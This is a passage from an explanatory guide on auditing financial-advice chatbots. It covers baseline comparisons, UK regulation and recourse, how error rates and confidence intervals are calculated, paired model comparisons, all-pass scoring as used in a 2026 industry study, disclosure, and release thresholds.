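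A chatbot that fails to correct a user who says the ISA allowance is £25,000 may therefore strengthen the mistake, which is a reason to rate such omissions more severely than a missing tip. But the experiments by Ross and colleagues measured people's beliefs, not what they did with their money.

Simpler tools can change behaviour. In a randomised trial that Ahmed and colleagues cite, a basic automated advice tool significantly improved borrowers' repayment decisions.

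### Choosing a fair comparison

Whether a chatbot does harm overall depends on what its users would have done without it. Human advice costs more than many households can afford, and Choukhmane and colleagues cite research finding that it can be poor and subject to conflicts of interest. In the stock-ranking study, a human expert correctly identified 85% of investors' preferences, compared with 70% for the chatbots. For the risk-taking investor, the figures were 89% and 53%. The comparison is rough because the expert interviewed only three participants per investor type and didn't go on to discuss the stocks.

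Web search, which some people would use instead of a chatbot, also has faults. Which? has found search engines showing adverts for paid US visa services that can charge over 400% more than the official ones. These adverts are similar to the tax-refund links in the chatbots' answers. The FCA's question-and-answer page sets a higher standard for chatbots to meet, because it was clear and relevant and participants didn't have to find it.

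The lifetime simulation suggests that people who would otherwise get no advice may gain from a chatbot even if it makes occasional mistakes. But that overall gain doesn't excuse a level 4 fault, because better saving habits among thousands of users don't help the one who loses a pension.

An auditor should pick the comparison that matches the decision. A bank that wants to replace its help pages should test customers with those pages and with the chatbot, as the FCA did. A charity whose clients can't afford an adviser has more reason to compare the chatbot with no advice, and to rate the harm people come to on their own on the same severity scale.

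### Who bears the loss

In the UK, users normally bear the loss from a general-purpose chatbot's mistake. The FCA does not regulate these chatbots, and *The Mills Review*, an FCA report on AI in consumer finance, notes that formal routes to recourse will not apply to their advice. In the survey of young investors described in the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated. Another 32% wrongly expected compensation from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme or the Financial Ombudsman Service if the advice went wrong.

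A fine-tuned finance chatbot may fall within the FCA's remit. According to International Adviser, the FCA thinks that tools set up specifically to give financial advice probably would. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says that the Consumer Duty, which requires regulated firms to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers, will not change. The FCA plans to review which activities it regulates, but its head of consumer investments has said it won't push for new AI legislation, as Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports.

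For now, the FCA is asking AI companies to explain the limits of their financial advice through clear and consistent disclaimers. Jessica Rusu, its chief data and information officer, made the request in a speech on 19 October 2026, reported in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026). Users would still have no protection even if a disclaimer warned them of this.

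Chen reports that the December 2025 oversight report from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, calls for formal governance of generative AI and human review of what customers see. Chen describes these as requirements, but a firm should check FINRA's text to see which are binding and which are recommendations.

Before rating begins, the auditor should find out which company is accountable for the chatbot and whether its users can claim compensation. If users can't, experts should not count compensation as a way to recover a loss, which may move some faults from level 2 to level 3.

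## Calculating and comparing error rates

Suppose an auditor puts 200 questions to a savings chatbot, once each, and the answers contain 2,000 claims. Annotators find factual errors or hallucinated context in 90 of the claims, spread over 60 answers. Another 20 answers contain no such claim but omit a required fact. In 24 answers the experts rate at least one fault at level 3 or 4 on the harm scale, and the auditor counts each of those answers as one severe error. These invented results give four error rates:

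| What the auditor counts | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims | 90 / 2,000 | 4.5% |
| Answers with a faulty claim | 60 / 200 | 30% |
| Answers with a faulty claim or an omission | 80 / 200 | 40% |
| Answers with a severe error | 24 / 200 | 12% |

The 4.5% claim rate and the 40% answer rate are both accurate, so a developer could advertise the first while a critic quotes the second. The claim rate helps a developer find mistakes, but adding safe facts to an answer lowers it without fixing any errors. Users also act on whole answers, so the answer rates are closer to what they experience.

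The claim rate can't be converted into an answer rate because faulty claims cluster in the same answers. If the 90 faulty claims were distributed at random among answers of ten claims each, about 74 answers would contain at least one. Only 60 do, which could happen if several mistakes in an answer followed from one false premise.

The claim rate can be calculated in two ways. If one answer has 2 claims and another has 18, and each contains one faulty claim, pooling the claims gives an error rate of 2 out of 20, or 10%. Averaging the two answers' rates (50% and 5.6%) gives 28%. Pooling gives long answers more weight, while averaging makes a single mistake in a short answer count heavily, so the auditor should choose a method before grading.

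Asking each question several times adds another choice. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 questions five times:

| | Average failure rate | Questions failed at least once | Questions failed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A gets the same 20 questions wrong in every run | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Chatbot B gets every question wrong in one run out of five | 20% | 100% | 0% |

A person who asks either chatbot one question has a 20% risk of getting a wrong answer. The developer of chatbot A can look for 20 missing or mistaken facts, while chatbot B evidently has the right answers but produces them unreliably. The average error rate is the best headline figure. The share of questions failed at least once should be reported with the number of runs, because it grows as runs are added. A chatbot that fails a question 10% of the time has a 41% chance of failing it at least once in five runs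 and a 65% chance in ten.

### How far to trust a rate

A different random draw of 200 questions would have given a slightly different number of severe errors. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If auditors repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the chatbot's true rate. The Wilson interval is a good choice for error rates:

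$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 24 severe errors in 200 answers, p is 0.12 and the interval runs from 8.2% to 17.2%. The highest plausible value for the true rate is therefore about twice the lowest.

Asking four times as many questions would narrow the interval only by about half, to between 10% and 14%, if the rate stayed at 12%. Results for single topics are much less certain than the total. If 40 of the questions are about pensions and 5 of those answers contain severe errors, the rate is 12.5% but the interval runs from about 5% to 26%, which is too wide to establish whether the chatbot is worse on pensions than on other topics.

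A chatbot may make severe errors even if an audit finds none. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no severe errors in 300 independent answers is $(1-r)^{300}$. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 1%, so a clean result rules out rates much above 1%, but not 1% itself. The *rule of three* approximates this 5% threshold for r by dividing 3 by the number of answers. At a 1% rate, a chatbot that gives 20,000 answers a month would make about 200 severe errors, and the audit could have missed them all.

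The interval accounts only for random variation in which questions the auditor selects, and it assumes that they are chosen at random from those people ask. It does not account for grading mistakes, so error rates from a judge model also need the separate correction for judge error.

### Why five runs are not five questions

Asking 200 questions five times each produces 1,000 answers, but using n = 1,000 in the formula makes the interval too narrow. If 120 of the answers contained severe errors, that interval would run from 10% to 14%. A chatbot that has learned the wrong ISA allowance will probably give it in all five runs, so the last four add almost no information about the questions the auditor didn't ask.

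The size of the problem depends on how closely runs of one question agree. With k questions, m runs of each and a correlation ρ between runs of the same question, the answers carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If ρ is 0.8, the 1,000 answers are worth about 238, and the interval widens to between 8% and 17%, hardly better than asking each question once. Forty questions asked five times would be worth about 48. An auditor who can afford to grade 200 answers will therefore learn more about the overall rate from 200 questions than from 40 questions repeated.

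A simpler method, *bootstrapping*, avoids estimating ρ. Software draws 200 questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, keeps all five runs of each, and recalculates the rate. It repeats this about 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the resulting rates forms the interval. *Same Person, Different Advice* bootstrapped by household in this way, with 2,000 draws, and used the same draws for every model to compare the models fairly.

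### Variation between runs and between tools

Repeated runs show how much an answer varies when nothing has changed, and any comparison needs that baseline. *Same Person, Different Advice*, released in October 2026, tested seven general-purpose models on the profiles of 800 real US households, asking what share of their savings to hold in stocks. The researchers submitted the prompts for 200 households twice. They also changed one detail, replacing the household's 2007 answer to a question about risk tolerance with its 2009 answer. In the underlying survey, 41% of the households that the researchers could compare had answered differently the second time.

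| Model | Average change, same prompt twice | Average change, 2009 risk answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.6 points | 14.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.0 | 10.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.5 | 15.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.7 | 15.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4.2 | 16.3 |

The second column includes households whose risk answer stayed the same. Among those whose answer changed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the most consistent recommendations when the same prompt was repeated, but its recommended share still moved by nearly 15 points when the risk answer came from a different year. An auditor who only reruns identical prompts can therefore overestimate a model's stability. Setting the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero did not detectably change these larger swings.

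None of these figures is an error rate, because the researchers didn't assume that any household had one correct allocation. Steadier advice isn't always better. When the researchers told the models that answers to the risk question are unreliable, the swings shrank by 4 to 9 points for six of the seven models. But the models then recommended 22% in stocks, instead of 4%, to clients who had refused all financial risk. Asking the client a clarifying question worked much better in a scripted test. Advice moved by only 1.9 points when the client said that the new answer was a mistake, compared with 33.5 points when the models advised at once, and it still responded fully when the client confirmed a change. An auditor who finds that a new version of a chatbot varies less should check whether its advice still responds to what the user says.

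Answers also vary between products. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes a University of Georgia study, published in June 2026, in which researchers gave three invented cases to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, changing only the person's race and gender. All seven tools recommended withdrawing 4% of retirement savings a year in every version, which matches traditional planning advice. They disagreed about emergency savings for a 30-year-old parent who earns $100,000. Claude recommended $37,500 whatever the parent's race or gender, about $10,000 more than the others' average. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger funds for women and African Americans than for white men.

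In the investment case, Meta AI suggested fewer stocks for women, and DeepSeek told African Americans to hold no cash. Gemini recommended seeing a professional instead of giving an amount. The researchers thought the advice was sound overall, so a fact-checker might have passed most of it. Each gap could reflect race or gender, or only the normal variation in the tool's answers for the same person. An auditor who repeats this kind of test should therefore run each version several times and compare the gap between groups with the gap between runs.

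### Comparing the chatbot with its base model

Suppose the fine-tuned chatbot and its base model each answer the same 200 questions once, and graders apply the same rules to both:

| | Fine-tuned model right | Fine-tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model right** | 136 | 30 |
| **Base model wrong** | 14 | 20 |

The fine-tuned model is wrong on 50 questions (25%) and the base model on 34 (17%). Their separate 95% intervals overlap, at about 19% to 31% and 12% to 23%, but this overlap doesn't mean the difference could be chance, because both models answered the same questions. The 136 questions that both got right and the 20 that both got wrong don't help determine which model is better.

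*McNemar's test* uses only the other 44. If fine-tuning made no difference overall, each of those questions would be equally likely to go against either model, and the split would be close to 22 each. With b questions that only the fine-tuned model got wrong and c that only the base model got wrong,

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-14)^2}{30+14} = \frac{256}{44} \approx 5.8$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016. If fine-tuning had no overall effect, a split at least this uneven would therefore turn up in about 1.6% of audits. Ignoring the pairing and comparing 25% with 17% as if the models had answered different questions gives a p-value of about 0.05, so the paired design extracts noticeably more from the same grading. When b and c add up to fewer than about 25, the auditor should use the exact version of the test, which calculates the probability from coin tosses.

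The auditor should report the size of the change as well. Fine-tuning added 8 percentage points to the error rate, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 14:

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = 0.08 \pm 0.064$$

A change can be statistically detectable but too small to matter much. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, rewording the prompts detectably changed the models' swings in 5 of 21 comparisons, but the largest of those changes was 2.5 points, while the swings themselves were 12 to 20 points.

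McNemar's test also detects only a net change, so its statistic is zero whenever gains and losses are equal, however many there are. The auditor should run the test again on severe errors alone, since a chatbot can make fewer errors overall but more severe ones. If the auditor runs each question several times, the 1,000 pairs of answers aren't independent, so the auditor can instead calculate each question's failure rate under both models and bootstrap the average difference.

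Testing every topic separately makes false alarms more likely. With 20 topics and a cut-off of 0.05, an average of one topic would look significantly worse even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. It is best to name one main comparison in advance and treat the others as leads to follow up.

### What all-pass scoring does to the result

All of these calculations need a rule for when an answer counts as wrong. Under all-pass scoring, an answer that meets 15 of its 16 required criteria fails, exactly like one that meets none. If a chatbot meets each criterion 95% of the time and the criteria are independent, the share of answers that pass is

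$$0.95^{16} \approx 0.44$$

so 56% of the answers fail. The number of criteria affects the result as much as the chatbot's accuracy does:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | 4 criteria | 8 criteria | 16 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% pass | 43% pass | 19% pass |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

If 16 criteria were independent, a chatbot would have to meet each one 99.3% of the time for 90% of its answers to meet them all and pass. In practice, criteria are rarely independent. A chatbot that misunderstands a question may miss many of them at once, which concentrates the misses in fewer answers and raises the pass rate. If answers met 95% of the 16 criteria on average, the pass rate could be anything from 20%, if no answer missed more than one, to 95%, if every failing answer missed all 16.

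### Where a 57% failure rate comes from

In September 2026, Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) applied this rule to money questions. The company tested 18 general-purpose models, including free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, on 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax, debt, student loans and mortgages. It asked each question five times, producing more than 10,000 answers. According to Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026), an answer had to contain every required figure, rule, warning and deadline to pass. The headline figures exclude one model that its developer had retired.

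| Group | Answers that failed |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models | 57% |
| Easiest questions (general knowledge, no calculation) | 46% |
| Hard questions (several parts, interacting tax rules, precise figures) | 88% |
| Paid-for models | 49% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Free models, hardest questions | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, the best model | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, hard questions | 67% |
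| Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst model | 82% |

The gap between free and paid models matters because people who can't afford an adviser are probably the most likely to rely on a free chatbot. The ranking of individual models is less certain than one might expect from 10,000 answers, because every model answered the same 121 questions. If a model always passed or failed all five runs of a question, a failure rate of 39% would have a 95% interval of about 31% to 48%. Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* lists Grok 4.5 at 59% and ChatGPT 5.6 Luna at 58%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Randall gives 56% for Luna at its "max" setting.

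The types of failure show what the 57% consists of. Randall reports shares of the failures, and multiplying each by 57% gives a share of all answers, on the assumption that each failed answer belongs to only one type:

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in a way no other type covers | 37.1% | 21.1% |
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5% |
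| Fabricated a rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Gave out-of-date guidance | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| All other types | 36.1% | 20.6% |

On that assumption, at least 55% of the failures were omissions, and about 3.5% of answers contained an invented rule, though the true share could be higher if an answer can have several failures. Because most failures were omissions, "wrong 57% of the time" is a misleading summary, and Randall's phrase "incorrect or incomplete" is better. Even at 3.5%, someone who asked ten unrelated questions would have roughly a 30% chance of getting at least one invented rule.

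Some of the mistakes in this test could be very expensive. Actuarial Post reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave pension advice that could have led to a £17,500 tax charge. A Claude model also invented a rule that graduates who move abroad can stop repaying their student loans, and a Gemini model wrongly told a borrower that a mortgage payment holiday wouldn't affect their credit score. The pension example doesn't show how often such severe errors occur, and all-pass scoring counts it the same as an answer that leaves out one deadline, so severe errors need their own rate.

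Saturn sells AI software to financial advisers and, according to Randall, its customers include more than 750 firms and 6,500 advisers. It stands to gain if people distrust free chatbots and pay for advice instead. In July, Professional Adviser's *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* (2026) described its plans for an AI product that would make smaller clients worth serving. The launch was due in September, the month the audit came out. This interest doesn't make the 57% figure wrong, but Saturn chose the questions and the criteria, and both greatly affect the result. Anyone who relies on the figure should examine them along with a sample of marked answers.

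### The case for all-pass scoring

Partial credit can be just as misleading in the other direction, because a saver can't use the correct part of an answer without knowing which part is wrong. In its 2026 test of 15 money questions, Which? marked each answer out of 20 on accuracy, honesty, relevance, clarity and ethical responsibility. An answer with no marks for accuracy could in principle still score 80 out of 100.

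Omissions can also be the most harmful part of an answer. In the Saturn test, some models recommended clearing the debts with the highest interest first. That is standard advice for credit cards, but as Actuarial Post points out, someone who followed it before paying rent or council tax could face eviction or a visit from bailiffs. Such an answer might pass a sentence-by-sentence fact-check, but it would fail an all-pass rule that includes "put priority bills first" among its criteria.

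The scoring rule can change a score a lot even when the test stays the same. In earlier results from Vals AI's test of analysts' research tasks, no model scored above 58% with partial credit, and none reached 46% when answers had to be perfect. Newer models have raised the top score.

All-pass scoring is fair if experts require only the facts a user can't safely do without. The reference answer for the £25,000 ISA question has three required facts, and a chatbot that included each one 95% of the time would pass 86% of the time. If the list also had a dozen facts that were desirable but not essential, all-pass scoring would mostly measure thoroughness. An auditor can avoid much of the argument over whether the scoring is fair by reporting the all-pass failure rate beside the share of answers with a false claim and the share with a severe error.

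### What to disclose

Readers of an audit report need enough detail to work out what a percentage refers to and to repeat the calculation. The report should give:

- the chatbot's exact version and settings, the date of the test, the instructions it received and whether it could search documents or the web
- where the questions came from, how many there were in each group, and how the auditor weighted the groups
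- the number of runs per question and how the auditor combined them
- the rule for failing an answer, with the typical number of required criteria
- rates for claims, answers and severe errors, each with its count, its interval and the base model's result
- who wrote the reference answers and who graded, how well the graders agreed, and any correction for a judge model's mistakes
- refusals, unreadable replies, repeated requests and anything else left out of the results
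- who paid for the audit and what they sell.

Exclusions need particular care because they are easy to make after seeing the results. *Same Person, Different Advice* sets a good example of disclosure. It reports that four of 77,014 replies were unreadable. It also discloses 341 retried or repeated attempts, and an early run of 7,182 requests in which a data-coding quirk had made every risk rating one point too high. The researchers released that run but did not use it. For one experiment, they fixed the prompts, tests and analysis code before collecting any answers, so they could not choose the most flattering analysis later.

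If publishing the whole test would let developers train on it, the auditor can publish a random sample of questions with their reference answers and marked replies, and let an independent reviewer inspect the rest.

### Setting a release threshold

A bank should set its acceptable error rate before it sees the audit results. It can start from the number of people affected. At 20,000 answers a month, a 2% limit on severe errors would allow 400 severe errors a month. A bank that can't justify that many needs a lower limit, or should block the chatbot from answering questions on the topics that cause these errors.

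The whole plausible range should then meet the limit, not just the observed rate. Three severe errors in 200 answers is 1.5%, but the true rate could easily be above 2%. For a bank that wants 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 2%, the approximate requirements are:

| Severe errors found | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 150 |
| 1 | 240 |
| 2 | 315 |

These numbers assume a random sample of questions, each run once. A small test can also easily fail a good chatbot. A chatbot with a true severe-error rate of 1%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of answering 150 questions without a severe error. With 600 questions, the bank could allow six severe errors at the same confidence level, and that chatbot would pass about 60% of the time.

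Level 4 faults, such as those that could lead to a customer losing their home, need a separate and much stricter limit. By the rule of three, an audit needs about 3,000 answers with no level 4 faults to show that they occur in fewer than one answer in 1,000, and few banks will pay for that. A more realistic policy is to stop the release if the audit finds any level 4 fault and, regardless of the result, to send questions about matters such as pension transfers or threatened eviction to a person.

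A second threshold should limit how much worse the chatbot may be than its base model. If the bank will tolerate an increase of up to 3 points, the top of the interval for the difference should be below 3. In the worked comparison, the top is about 14, so the chatbot fails.

When a chatbot fails, its developer should correct the cause before it is retested on new questions. Retesting without a real change only gives the chatbot another chance to pass by luck. A chatbot exactly at the 2% limit has a 5% chance of passing one audit of this kind, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

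### When to repeat the audit

**After retraining**, the auditor should rerun the whole test, because new training can damage answers on subjects it didn't cover. The auditor should then compare the new version with both the previous version and the base model, using McNemar's test in the same way for each. The same applies after any change to the base model, instructions or search system. General-purpose models can change quickly. Saturn's September report covered Grok 4.5, and *Same Person, Different Advice* was testing Grok 4.7 by October.

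When a rule changes but the chatbot itself hasn't, a smaller test may be enough. Experts first find and rewrite every reference answer that depends on the rule. The auditor then asks those questions again, along with some about similar rules that stayed the same, to see whether an updated document or instruction has made the chatbot confuse the two. The auditor can run this check when the change is announced, before it takes effect, since users will start asking about it that day.

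A new tax year calls for a broader check even if the headline allowances are the same. In the UK, reference answers that expire on 5 April need renewing before anyone grades against them. Questions that say "this year" now have a different answer, so a chatbot that passed in March may now be wrong, even with unchanged software, because it still gives the old answer.

Each repeat audit should reuse some earlier questions whose answers are still correct and add new ones. The reused questions allow a paired comparison with the last audit, and the new questions help auditors detect whether the old ones have leaked into the training data.
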